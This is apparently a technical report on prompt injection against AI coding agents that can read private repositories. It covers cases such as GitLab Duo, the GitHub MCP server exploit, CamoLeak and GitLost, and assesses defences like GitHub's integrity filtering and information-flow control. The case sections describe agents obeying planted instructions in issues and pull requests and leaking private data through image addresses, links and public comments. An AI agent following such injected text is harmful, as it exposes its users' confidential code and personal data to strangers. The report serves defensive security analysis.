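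Text also gets past checks companies have built for code. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that malware scanners look for things like network calls, file changes and disguised code, whereas jqwik's new version only printed a sentence. The new version also passed provenance checks, which confirm who built a package and from what source, because the real maintainer had released it in the normal way.

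An agent may also have more authority than the library. In NVIDIA's test, Codex had no internet access, so the library's code was largely confined to the isolated environment. But Codex could open a pull request, and it wrote the summary that a reviewer would read. If the library had added the delay itself, Codex might have noticed and reported it.

Not everyone who can write upstream text controls the upstream project. A contributor who could never get a backdoor past the maintainers may still get a documentation fix accepted, or have a branch name quoted in a bot's pull request, so inserting text is easier for them than inserting malicious code.

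## What happens when an agent reads public text and can open private repositories?

A stranger can steal from a private repository even if trusted engineers wrote every line in it. The stranger writes an instruction somewhere public, such as an issue in an open-source project, and waits for an agent that can read both the issue and the private repository. If the agent follows the instruction, it opens a private file and copies its contents to a place the stranger can read.

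Suppose the payroll company also publishes a small open-source program that customers use to import their staff records. An administrator sets up an agent to answer issues in that program's public repository and, to save time, gives it a token that opens every repository the company owns. Anyone with a GitHub account can now write to an agent that can read the private billing code.

### The lethal trifecta

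Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The payroll company's agent has all three. Its token gives it access to private code, strangers write the issues it reads, and it replies in public. Removing any one of these would prevent the theft. With a narrower token, for example, a stranger might still get the agent to post nonsense, but it would have no private code to post. The trifecta only covers theft, since an agent that can't send data out can still damage any code it has permission to change.

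Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the attacks of this kind that researchers had reported, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes leave the agent as easy to steer as before, and each covers only products that one vendor controls. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, and no vendor can check every combination.

Willison also distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again.

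### Assistants that use their user's access

In March 2024, GitLab received a report of such an attack on its chat assistant, Duo Chat. In *Prompt injection in combination with markdown links in Duo Chat*, joaxcar (2024) describes posting a comment on an issue in a public project. When another user asked Duo Chat about that issue, the assistant fetched an issue from a private project, which the attacker couldn't open. It then offered the user a link whose address contained the private text. Clicking the link sent the text to the attacker's site.

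For the attack to succeed, the user had to ask two questions and click the link, and joaxcar's planted instructions worked about one time in three. joaxcar thought the injection would be hard to prevent and suggested dealing with the links instead, for example by allowing only approved sites or warning users before they left GitLab.

In February 2025, the security company Legit Security reported an attack on GitLab Duo that needed no click. Its *Remote Prompt Injection in GitLab Duo Leads to Source Code Theft*, published that May, describes hiding instructions in the code of a merge request to a public project. When a user who also worked on a private project asked Duo an ordinary question about the file, Duo copied code changes from the private project into the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser sent that address to the attacker's server when it tried to load the image.

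Duo could see everything the user could, so the same method could have exposed confidential issues about security flaws that GitLab's customers had not yet fixed. The researchers also got Duo to follow instructions planted in descriptions, comments and commit messages. In response, GitLab stopped Duo from displaying images and forms that point to sites outside gitlab.com. This blocks the route for sending data out, much as joaxcar had suggested doing for links.

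Later that May, Invariant Labs, which develops security software for agents, demonstrated the problem in a setup that users assemble themselves. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) concerns GitHub's own MCP server, which connects an AI application to a GitHub account. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, running Claude Opus 4, to a test account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private ones. They placed a malicious issue in the public repository, then asked Claude to look at the open issues, as the account's owner might.

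Claude read the private repositories and opened a pull request in the public one. The pull request revealed the name of a private project and the test user's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each use of a tool, but Invariant Labs says many people allow every use and stop watching.

*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, published by heise online, explains that the agent could see private information because it was using the user's account. The attack did not exploit a bug in the server, and Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. It proposed a rule that stops an agent from using a second repository in the same session. An agent that had read the public issues could then no longer open a private repository, but the rule would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories.

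In August 2025, GitHub announced that the server scans tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This partial measure could keep a token out of a public pull request, but it would help much less against the leak in Invariant Labs' test, because a salary or a travel plan doesn't look like a token.

Legit Security published a similar attack on GitHub's Copilot Chat in October 2025. The researcher, Omer Mayraz (Underhill, 2025, *CamoLeak*), hid instructions in the description of a pull request. When a different user asked Copilot to explain the pull request, Copilot followed the instructions with that user's permissions. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, Copilot could read a private repository inside a private organisation.

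GitHub already blocked the route that had worked on GitLab. Copilot's answers could not load images directly from outside sites, and GitHub fetched approved images through its own server. Mayraz found a way to send data out through that server and copied the description of an undisclosed security flaw from an issue in a private project. In another test, Copilot searched the user's code for a cloud access key and leaked the result. GitHub turned off images in Copilot Chat altogether, which fixed the problem by 14 August 2025.

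With assistants like these, the public project does not have to belong to the company whose data is leaked. An engineer might ask Copilot about a stranger's pull request in an unrelated open-source project while using an account that also has access to their employer's private code. A company with no public repositories could therefore have been exposed to CamoLeak.

### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, lets a team describe an agent's job in ordinary language and run it through GitHub Actions. The agent can then answer issues without an employee prompting it. Noma Security, which sells security software for AI agents, tested what a stranger could do with such an agent.

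Levi, in *GitLost*, published on 6 July 2026, describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue to a person or program. The agent read the issue's title and body and could post a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, both public and private. The attack had four steps:

1. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a customer meeting, but one of its requests was for a file from a private repository.
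2. The issue was then up for assignment, which started the workflow. Levi writes that an automation assigned it, while MCP Directory's *GitLost*, which examines the published test files, reports that the researchers did so themselves.
3. The agent fetched the README from the public repository and another from the private one.
4. The workflow posted the contents of both as a comment under the public issue, where anyone could read them.

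The second step affects how easily a stranger could repeat the attack. A maintainer who assigns issues by hand might notice the odd request, but if the project assigns new issues automatically, the agent may read the issue before any person does. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

The leaked private README contained only a title and a one-line description. But the method did not depend on the file's length, and the agent could have copied other files that its token let it read. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) confirms that Noma used its own repositories instead of a real organisation's. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) adds that the researchers also targeted a third repository, which was public and had no README.

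The workflow's safeguards included giving its agent read-only access to GitHub, so the agent had to pass a draft of the comment to a separate job for posting. MCP Directory found that the workflow limited this job to adding a comment but did not check whether the text came from another repository. The agent read a private file and the job posted its contents in a public comment, and the workflow's rules allowed both steps.

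GitHub also describes a step that removes secrets and unapproved web addresses from an agent's output. Another step checks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets or malicious code before anything appears in public. An ordinary README contains no passwords or malicious code, so only the check for prompt injection had much chance of stopping this one. Levi tried several wordings of the request before one got past the safeguards.

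GitHub's integrity filter, which by default hides outsiders' text from agents in public repositories, could make the attack harder. A test in the researchers' own repositories is weak evidence of whether the filter would hide text from a real outsider.

### A flaw or a bad configuration?

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. Several developers disagreed, some in comments on the test issue. MCP Directory confirms their main point, that the workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository and the agent could open the private one because the researchers had given it a separate, broader token.

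According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow can't read other repositories by default. Someone has to create a personal access token that grants access to them and add it to the workflow. GitHub also advises users to give an agent access to as few repositories as possible. One developer compared the test to giving an ordinary automated job access to the company's secrets and running it on strangers' pull requests, which would be the company's own fault.

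MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to create the conditions it tests, and that the useful question is how many organisations use a similar token in a similar workflow. It suspects that many do, because using one token for everything is convenient, but it has no count.

The developers are right that GitHub's defaults would have prevented this leak. But a company may have a good reason to change them, for instance if its agent answers questions about how a public program works with a private one. The company then depends on the remaining safeguards, which failed in Levi's test.

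Noma told GitHub about the problem before publishing. It proposed that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the warning and had not responded to questions from The Register, a technology news site. Kiteworks, which sells data security products, says in *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word* that GitHub did update its documentation afterwards, but does not describe the change. MCP Directory found no code fix as of July 2026.

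Cross (2026) reported in September, in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*, that nobody had confirmed a real attack using GitLost. Strangers do try to inject instructions into public projects. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that it had observed attempts in repositories with AI workflows, and many of the attacks in Nakibly and Babo's census were meant to steal secrets. These findings do not establish that anyone has taken a private repository's contents this way.

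An agent that can read private data and post publicly can also leak that data by mistake, even when no attacker has written anything it reads. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, identified more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations on public GitHub pages. Developers had asked coding agents to attach screenshots of their changes for review, and the agents had posted them publicly.

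### What failed in each case

| Case | Where the stranger's text was | Access the agent used | What leaked in the test | Way out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo Chat, March 2024 | Comment on a public issue | The user's | A private issue | A link the user clicked | joaxcar proposed restricting links |
| GitLab Duo, May 2025 | Code in a public merge request | The user's | Code changes in a private project | An image the browser tried to load | GitLab blocked images and forms from outside sites |
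| GitHub MCP server, May 2025 | Public issue | The user's | Personal details and a private project's name | A public pull request | Invariant Labs proposed one repository per session; GitHub later added a scan for secrets |
| Copilot Chat (CamoLeak), October 2025 | Description of a pull request | The user's | An undisclosed security flaw | Images loaded through GitHub's server | GitHub turned off images in the chat |
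| GitHub Agentic Workflows (GitLost), July 2026 | Public issue | A token the researchers added | A private README | A public comment | No code fix as of July 2026 |

The stranger's account never gained access to a private repository in these tests. The visibility settings worked as designed, refusing the stranger and admitting users or programs with valid credentials. The weakness was that each agent, acting as a confused deputy, read a stranger's text while holding credentials that opened private material.

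Bell and LaPadula's second rule, "No write down", would have stopped all five leaks. It lets an agent write only to places at its own secrecy level or higher. If the private repository is at level 1 and the public thread is at level 0, an agent working at level 1 may read the private file but may not write to the thread.

GitHub and GitLab use visibility settings to control who can read a private repository, but they let anyone who can open a private file paste its contents into a public comment. Companies rely on employees' judgement not to do this. An agent's judgement is a poor substitute because public text written by a stranger can change what the agent decides to do.

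Making a repository private keeps strangers' accounts out, but it doesn't control what an authorised reader does with the contents, and an agent is an authorised reader that strangers can influence. In InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, the technology executive Vijendra Malhotra goes too far in concluding that a private repository "was never a security boundary", only an organisational one that held while every reader was an employee.

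How private data leaks also affects how easily a vendor can stop it. GitLab and GitHub could restrict images because a chat assistant is still useful without them. Public comments and pull requests are harder to restrict because posting them is often the agent's job.

### Setups that are not exposed

An agent whose credentials open only the public repository where it works can't leak a private one. This is the default for GitHub's agentic workflows. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026) announced in June that teams could run them with GitHub Actions' built-in token, which removes one reason to create a broader token. An engineer who connects an MCP server can get the same protection by using a token limited to a single repository. But Microsoft points out that the machine running a workflow may also hold cloud credentials and keys for publishing software.

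An agent that opens private repositories but never reads outsiders' text is also safe from this attack. Keeping that text out is hard, though, because support tickets and copied open-source files contain it.

It is harder to be sure that an agent cannot send data out. Willison considers the routes almost limitless, because even loading an image or offering a link can carry data. GitHub lets a team hold an agent's public comments until a person approves them, so a reviewer could spot a private file before it appears in public.

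A company can also split the work between two agents, one with a token for public repositories and the other with a token for private ones. The separation fails if the first agent can influence what the second reads, as in RyotaK's attack on pairs of Claude Code workflows. If the company wants the second agent to fix bugs that strangers report in public, it has to pass on at least some of what they wrote. The second agent then has both private data and untrusted content, so the company has to make sure the agent can't publish anything.

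## What do coding tools assume about private repositories?

Several makers of coding tools now check who wrote a text before an agent reads it or acts on it, but some of these checks work only in public repositories. GitHub hides strangers' text from agents in public threads, but in a private repository it either doesn't run the check or treats every item as trusted.

### Lockdown mode

In December 2025, GitHub added lockdown mode to its MCP server. In public repositories, this mode gives the agent only text written by people with push access (permission to change the code). According to GitHub's announcement, the server returns an error if the agent requests an issue or pull request by anyone else, and it filters out their comments and reviews when the agent requests those from a thread. Users have to turn the mode on, and "Private repositories are unaffected".

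At the same time, GitHub began removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and some hidden text from issues and pull requests before passing them to a model. This cleaning is on by default, and GitHub does not limit it to public repositories, but it does not remove instructions written in visible text.

Lockdown mode's test would be useful inside a company. If it worked in private repositories, the billing agent in the earlier example would receive issues and comments from 20 people instead of 2,104.

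Lockdown mode can also block too much. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a small test by a Japanese IT company. With the mode on, the tester requested two issues from one of GitHub's own public repositories. One issue's author had no push access and the other's should have had it, but the server refused both requests. According to the error messages, the tester's token could not look up other people's permissions in that repository. If this is typical, turning on lockdown mode could stop an engineer's agent from reading any issues in an upstream project, including those by its maintainers, while the agent still reads everything in the company's private repositories.

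GitHub also offers lockdown mode in Agentic Workflows. Its guide lists jobs for which a public project can safely turn the mode off, such as sorting issues and detecting spam, because they require the agent to read what strangers write.

### How integrity filtering works

Agentic Workflows also has a filter with more than two settings, called integrity filtering. When an agent requests issues, comments or pull requests, a gateway between the agent and GitHub assigns each item an integrity level, then removes and logs any item below the workflow's minimum. The model never receives the removed text, so the protection doesn't depend on the model's resistance to prompt injection.

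GitHub's reference page, in a version from May 2026, defines five levels, from highest to lowest:

| Level | What gets this level |
|---|---|
| Merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, by any author |
| Approved | Items by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests in public repositories that don't come from forks; items by recognised bots; **all items in private repositories** |
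| Unapproved | Items by contributors and first-time contributors |
| None | Items by accounts with no association or no history on GitHub |
| Blocked | Items by users on the workflow's blocked list |

The gateway first works out a base level, *b*, from the author association, whether the item has been merged, and the repository's visibility. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If the author is on the blocked list, the level is blocked, and no setting lets the item through.
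2. If the item has a refusal label, the level is none. (A label here is an ordinary GitHub tag that the team has chosen for this purpose.)
3. If the author is on the trusted list, the level is max(*b*, approved).
4. If the item has an approval label, the level is also max(*b*, approved).
5. Otherwise, the level is *b*.

A team can also let trusted members change an item's level with emoji reactions. By default, a thumbs-up raises it to approved and a thumbs-down lowers it to none. If an item has both, the thumbs-down overrides the thumbs-up, according to GitHub Next.

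Suppose a stranger reports a fault in the payroll company's public import program. The issue's base level is `none`, so an agent with a minimum of `approved` doesn't receive it. A maintainer reads the issue and adds an approval label, which raises its level to `approved`, the higher of the two, and lets the agent read it. But the stranger can still edit the issue after this review, and GitHub's reference page describes no rule that cancels the approval after an edit.

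In public repositories, the filter's minimum is `approved` unless the workflow sets another. GitHub's *Example*, a July 2026 guide to automated maintenance, gives the same default. In private and internal repositories, GitHub applies no filter unless the workflow sets one. According to the reference page, "Content from all users is accessible by default."

### What "approved" does in a private repository

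A company can turn the filter on in a private repository, but it has little to remove because GitHub treats every item there as approved. An earlier version of GitHub's reference page, also from May 2026, explained that this was "since only collaborators can access them". The later version keeps the rule but omits the explanation.

In a private repository, *b* is always approved or merged, so max(*b*, approved) equals *b*, and the trusted list and approval labels change nothing. Only the blocked list, refusal labels and disapproving reactions can lower an item's level. The table shows what each minimum removes, excluding reactions and, in public repositories, promoted items.

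| Minimum level | Removed in a public repository | Removed in a private repository |
|---|---|---|
| None | Items by blocked users | Items by blocked users |
| Unapproved | The same, plus items with a refusal label and items by accounts with no association | Items by blocked users and items with a refusal label |
| Approved | The same, plus items by contributors and first-time contributors | No more than "unapproved" removes |
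| Merged | Everything that has not been merged | Everything that has not been merged |

The reference page calls `approved` "a common, safe default for most workflows". If an engineer follows that advice in the billing repository, the agent can still receive text from all 2,104 possible writers, except any the company has blocked by name. GitHub suggests the trusted list for contractors, among others, but in a private repository they are already approved, like everyone else.

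Setting the minimum to merged removes unreviewed text, but it also removes text that many jobs need. Nobody can merge an issue, so an agent with this setting can't use GitHub's tools to read the ticket it is supposed to fix. The setting may suit an agent that only reviews or reorganises existing code. It also doesn't filter out copied open-source files, which reach the highest level as soon as someone merges them.

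GitHub's guide for public projects recommends using more than one agent. One reads and sorts issues from contributors, with its minimum set to "unapproved", and may only do light work like adding labels and comments. Agents that change code have their minimum set to "approved". In a private repository, both settings filter out the same items, so agents that change code read everything the sorting agent reads, and the two kinds of agent differ only in what they may do.

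Some workflows fetch text in a setup step before the agent starts, for example by saving a list of issues to a file. If the workflow has a minimum level, a proxy filters these requests too, but it does not apply the blocked list or refusal labels. In a private repository with a minimum level of "approved", a setup step therefore receives every item, including those the agent could not fetch.

Setting the filter's minimum to approved still has one use in a private repository. Unless the workflow limits which repositories the agent can read, the filter applies to everything the agent's token can access, including public projects. If the billing agent looks up a bug in the date library's public issue tracker, a minimum of approved should hide strangers' issues there, because the library's repository is public. Private repositories have no filter by default, and without one the agent would read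 those issues.

The gateway calculates an item's level from the repository's visibility, so the rule also affects public repositories that a company later makes private. According to GitHub's description, a stranger's old issue would rise from none to approved without anyone reading it. Nakibly and Babo found 34 of the 43 attacks in their census still online and unchanged. If one of those projects became private, its agents would treat the planted text as approved.

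### The model behind the filter

Integrity filtering is based on decentralised information flow control, a method for tracking where data came from and where it may go. GitHub Next explains that each item and each agent has two labels, which are unrelated to the labels on GitHub issues. The secrecy label records which private sources data came from, and the integrity label records how far to trust it. Each label is a set of tags.

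In the table, *S* is a secrecy label and *I* is an integrity label. For an agent, *I* is the minimum it accepts.

| Action | Secrecy condition | Integrity condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads an item | *S(item)* ⊆ *S(agent)* | *I(item)* ⊇ *I(agent)* |
| The agent writes to an item | *S(item)* ⊇ *S(agent)* | *I(item)* ⊆ *I(agent)* |

These are the Bell-LaPadula and Biba rules, with sets instead of numbered levels. Sets can separate two equally secret repositories. An agent with the tag {billing} can't read an item with the tag {salaries}, because neither set contains the other. If both repositories were at level 1 on a numbered scale, an agent allowed to read one could read the other.

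Suppose an agent has the secrecy label {billing} and a public issue has the empty label ∅. The agent can read the issue because ∅ ⊆ {billing}, but it cannot comment on the issue because {billing} ⊈ ∅. Like "No write down", this rule would have stopped the GitLost leak.

GitHub Next says that Agentic Workflows labels and tracks data from private repositories but does not yet stop the data from going to the wrong place. The integrity filter therefore can't prevent leaks between repositories. GitHub plans to add a control for this and to extend the system to sources such as Jira and Slack.

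A guard program specific to GitHub assigns the labels, and a separate program, the reference monitor, compares them and allows or blocks each request. The monitor doesn't need to interpret the labels, so GitHub can add support for Jira by writing a new guard without changing the monitor. But the monitor relies on the guard to assign the right labels. If the guard marks a customer's complaint as approved because it is in a private repository, the complaint passes the integrity check even when the monitor works correctly.

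GitHub Next also acknowledges that the filter can't protect against a compromised maintainer account, since text posted from it would count as approved. In a private repository, the same weakness extends to the account of anyone who can comment. For example, someone who stole the password of a marketing contractor with only Read access could post text that the filter would treat as approved.

GitHub relies on other controls to limit the damage, including a network firewall, an isolated environment and restrictions on what the agent may post or change. Agentic Workflows became generally available on 28 October 2026. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the read-only default and the separate jobs for making changes do not cover workflows that give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, so a company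 can remove these protections through its own configuration.

### Other protections that depend on visibility

GitHub has also treated public and private repositories differently in two recent changes to GitHub Actions. Since July 2026, it has automatically held workflow runs that look malicious until someone with write access approves them. GitHub introduced the hold because attackers were using stolen credentials to add workflows that steal secrets. The hold applies only to public repositories on github.com.

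A campaign in October tested that limit. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz recovered more than 13,500 planted branches from over 850 compromised accounts. The attackers' tool used each stolen token to add a workflow to every repository the token could open, and the workflow then exposed that repository's secrets. GitHub's hold blocked the attack in public repositories, but Wiz found workflows that had run to completion in private ones. Cloud logs confirmed that some of these workflows had used the victims' own cloud permissions without anyone approving the run.

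The campaign did not involve AI agents, and the figures do not show how many of the branches were in private repositories. An attacker with a token that can push code has little need to persuade an agent. But Gheist is evidence against the assumption that a trusted person controls every account in a private repository. Integrity filtering relies on that assumption too.

The second change concerns a trigger called *pull_request_target*, which can start a workflow when someone opens a pull request from a fork. The workflow runs with access to the main repository's secrets, so running the fork's code in it can expose them. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that public repositories would block the trigger from December 2 unless their owners allowed it. Private and internal repositories are exempt. If the payroll company allows forks of its billing repository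 and uses this trigger, an employee with only Read access could start a workflow that has access to the repository's secrets.

The rules on who may start an agent generally don't depend on whether a repository is public or private. GitHub's *Application card* states that Copilot's cloud agent responds only to people with write access to the repository, and the card doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, a training page, adds that comments from others "are ignored."

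Copilot can read issues written by people without write access, although that sentence seems to rule this out. In Guan's attack, Copilot read a planted instruction after someone in the project assigned it the issue. GitHub's card also describes removing hidden characters from issues and comments, which would be less necessary if the agent read only what trusted people wrote. The agent can also take context from Jira, Linear, Slack and Microsoft Teams, where GitHub's write permission doesn't control who can post.

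The card also lists limits that apply no matter who wrote the text the agent reads. Copilot's cloud agent can open only the repository it is working in and push to only one branch, and a firewall restricts its internet access by default. Each commit names as a co-author the person who started the task, which helps trace the request but doesn't identify who wrote the ticket.

Anthropic's Claude Code Action and OpenAI's Codex Action also check who starts them, but RyotaK showed that this doesn't control whose text they read. By default, anyone with write access can trigger a GitHub workflow (GitHub, 2026). Since June, companies have been able to limit this to particular people, roles or apps.

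| Rule or protection | Public repository | Private repository |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown mode, when turned on | Hides text by people without push access | No effect |
| Integrity filter, default setting | Minimum level of approved | No filter |
| Hold on suspicious workflow runs | On automatically | Not available |
| Block on *pull_request_target* | Default from 2 December 2026 | Not applied |
| Who may start Copilot's cloud agent | People with write access | The same |
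| Who may start Claude Code Action | People with write access, unless the project allows others | The same |
| Who may start Codex Action | Accounts that the project allows | The same |
| What GitLab's risk assessment counts as untrusted data for its agents | Public material from outside the customer's group of projects | No mention of emailed tickets inside the group |

Private repositories keep the checks on who may start an agent but lose most of GitHub's checks on whose text the agent may read. This leaves companies open to indirect triggering.

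### The case for trusting private content by default

These defaults are defensible because a company has approved every account that can post in its private repository, which shuts out the strangers who wrote most of the attacks in the public census. If GitHub can turn on only some protections without asking, it makes sense to start with public repositories, where anyone can post.

Filtering out colleagues' text would also keep useful information from the agent. If the billing agent received text only from people with push access, it would miss what 2,084 others write, including the tester who knows how to reproduce a fault and the support employee who reported it. It might then fix the wrong thing. Engineers would have to approve each useful comment, and some would probably turn the filter off. The agent's other limits, such as a token with narrow permissions and a firewall, can protect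 the company without hiding what its staff write.

This is a good reason to leave the filter off by default in a private repository, at least where employees write the tickets themselves, but a weaker reason to count every item as approved once a company has turned the filter on. A company that sets the minimum to "approved" has already accepted some inconvenience in return for protection. GitHub's rule gives it almost no protection, even though a setting with the same name hides strangers' text in public repositories.

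### Testing the case with a customer's complaint

Suppose the payroll company uses a sync connector to copy complaints from its website into the private billing repository as GitHub issues. A customer submits a complaint with an instruction planted in visible text, and the connector posts it under its own account. An engineer then starts an agent on the issue.

By default, the integrity filter is off, so the agent reads the complaint. If the company sets the filter's minimum to approved, the agent still reads it, because every item in a private repository counts as approved. Lockdown mode has no effect. Copilot's cloud agent, Claude Code Action and Codex Action would accept the request if the engineer has permission to start them. Removing hidden text doesn't help because the instruction is visible.

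Now suppose the connector posts the same complaint in the company's public repository, from an account with no association with the project. The issue's level is `none`, so the default filter hides it from the agent. The agent would see the same complaint in the private repository. GitHub trusts private items because only collaborators can access them, but the connector's account can post the words of a customer who isn't a collaborator.

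Making the repository public would not reliably solve the problem. If the connector posts under an employee's name, as Linear's Zendesk connector does in Linear, the complaint counts as approved in a public repository too. In a private repository, the complaint counts as approved even when the connector posts from its own account, which the filter could have recognised.

The company could put the connector's account on the blocked list, but the agent would then see none of the customers' complaints, and no label could override the block. A refusal label is more flexible. If the connector adds one to each issue it creates, a minimum of approved will hide the complaint from the agent until an engineer reads it and removes the label. Adding an approval label would not be enough, because refusal takes priority. The refusal label restores the kind of human check that public repositories have by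 default, but only if someone at the company knows which connectors carry strangers' words and sets up a label for each.

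## What can a company check instead of whether a repository is private?

A company can check which account posted each item or who wrote the text. The author matters more than the account, but trackers and repositories rarely identify the author, so the company also needs limits that apply whoever wrote the text.

### Ten items, three rules

Suppose the payroll company's agent reads ten items while working on a ticket in the private billing repository. A sync bot, which is the connector's own account, posted the ticket and its attachment. The mirror of the open-source date library runs under an employee's name. The company's trusted list includes the accounts of its staff, its contractors and the update bot, but not the sync bot.

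| Item | Account of record | Trusted by account? | Original author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's ticket | Sync bot | No | Customer |
| Attachment to the ticket | Sync bot | No | Customer |
| Employee's comment | Employee | Yes | Employee |
| Employee's comment with a customer's email pasted in | Employee | Yes | Employee and customer |
| Contractor's comment | Contractor | Yes | Contractor |
| Pull request quoting release notes | Update bot | Yes | Bot and upstream's maintainers |
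| Mirrored README | Employee | Yes | Upstream's contributors |
| Mirrored source file | Employee | Yes | Upstream's contributors |
| The team's own source file | Employee | Yes | Employee |
| Another team's design note | Employee | Yes | Employee |

If a company checks only whether the repository is private, it trusts all ten items. If it checks the account recorded for each item, it excludes the ticket and its attachment, but four of the remaining eight still contain outsiders' words. If it checks who originally wrote the text, it finds that three items are wholly by employees, one is by a contractor, and six contain text from outside.

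The third rule finds all six, but the company can't hide them all, because one is the ticket the agent is supposed to resolve. A label for the original author is more useful for deciding what the agent may do after reading an item than for deciding what to hide. For example, the agent might keep its permission to edit code after reading the design note, but need an engineer's approval after reading the ticket. The label also lets the company decide how to treat the contractor, who may help maintain the billing code or may work in marketing.

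Even a correct label doesn't show whether an author is responsible for the subject or was hired under false pretenses. The design note's author has no role in billing, and a fraudulent hire counts as an employee until someone discovers the fraud.

### Setting and carrying the labels

The best time to label a text is when it enters the company's systems. The sync connector can identify a ticket as coming from a customer, so it can label the ticket and the attachment separately, in case the agent opens one without the other. Whoever sets up a mirror can configure it to label every file it imports. An update bot can mark which lines it wrote and which it copied from upstream.

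The pasted email is harder to identify because a tracker receives typed and pasted words in the same way, so the employee has to mark the quotation. The tracker could compare each new comment with customers' tickets, but it would miss an email the employee had reworded.

Labels also have to survive copying and summarising. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for this. If *W(x)* is the set of people who may have written text *x*, and *R(x)* is the set of people who may read it, then a text made from *x* and *y* has the labels

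*W(xy)* = *W(x)* ∪ *W(y)* and *R(xy)* = *R(x)* ∩ *R(y)*

The employee and the customer are therefore both possible writers of a summary of the comment and the ticket. If the company uses only two integrity levels, trusted and untrusted, the summary is untrusted.

In the basic version of this method, a model's output takes on the labels of everything in its context, since nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used. This is safe, but the labels spread quickly. When the agent reads the customer's ticket and fixes the code, the customer becomes a possible writer of the fix. After the merge, the team's source file no longer counts as written only by employees. If nobody removes labels, most of the repository will eventually count as untrusted.

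Someone therefore needs the power to remove labels. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled rules for doing so as one of the field's unsolved problems. A company could remove the label once code passes review, but reviewers may miss a comment that could steer the next agent to read it.

Labels can also disappear when they should stay. The benchmark in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) covers thirteen kinds of flow that a tracking system has to catch. In some, a model rewords text over several steps, text influences a decision without appearing in the result, or an agent reuses text in a later session. At the payroll company, an agent might read a customer's ticket, save a "lesson" from it in the team's guidance file and load that file a week later as the team's own instructions. A system that tracks labels only within one session would miss that the lesson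 came from a customer's ticket.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that enforces such labels while an agent runs. It works in four steps:

1. Each tool labels the data it returns.
2. If the data is less trusted than the agent's context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or put a question about it to a second model that has no tools.
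4. Before each action with real consequences, FIDES checks the labels and blocks the action if they break the company's policy.

The model can also open the variable and read it in full, but its context then becomes untrusted, which blocks many later actions. This is Biba's low-water mark again, except that the agent can do some of its work without reading the text that would lower its integrity level.

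FIDES can also limit the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. A customer who controls the ticket could still make the answer wrong, but couldn't fit an instruction into it. A policy may therefore let the agent edit code even after using such an answer.

The researchers tested FIDES and an ordinary agent, both running on GPT-4o, on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and Slack tasks and 36 attacks. After removing cases that the benchmark had misjudged, they found that attacks succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on.

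The protection made the agent less useful. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some failures were intentional, because many banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. Fixing a bug from a customer's ticket is similar, so a coding agent might lose about as much. AgentDojo has no coding tasks to test this.

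The zero also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every attack was already labelled as untrusted. A company has no list of the fields attackers will use. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a comment and the tracker labels the comment as the employee's, FIDES will treat the customer's words as trusted.

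CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also separates the agent's plan from the data it handles, which *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes as isolating control flow (the order of the agent's steps) from data flow. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) says that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. This works well for a request to copy the titles of this week's tickets into a report, but badly for "fix this ticket", because the agent would have to choose its steps before reading the ticket.

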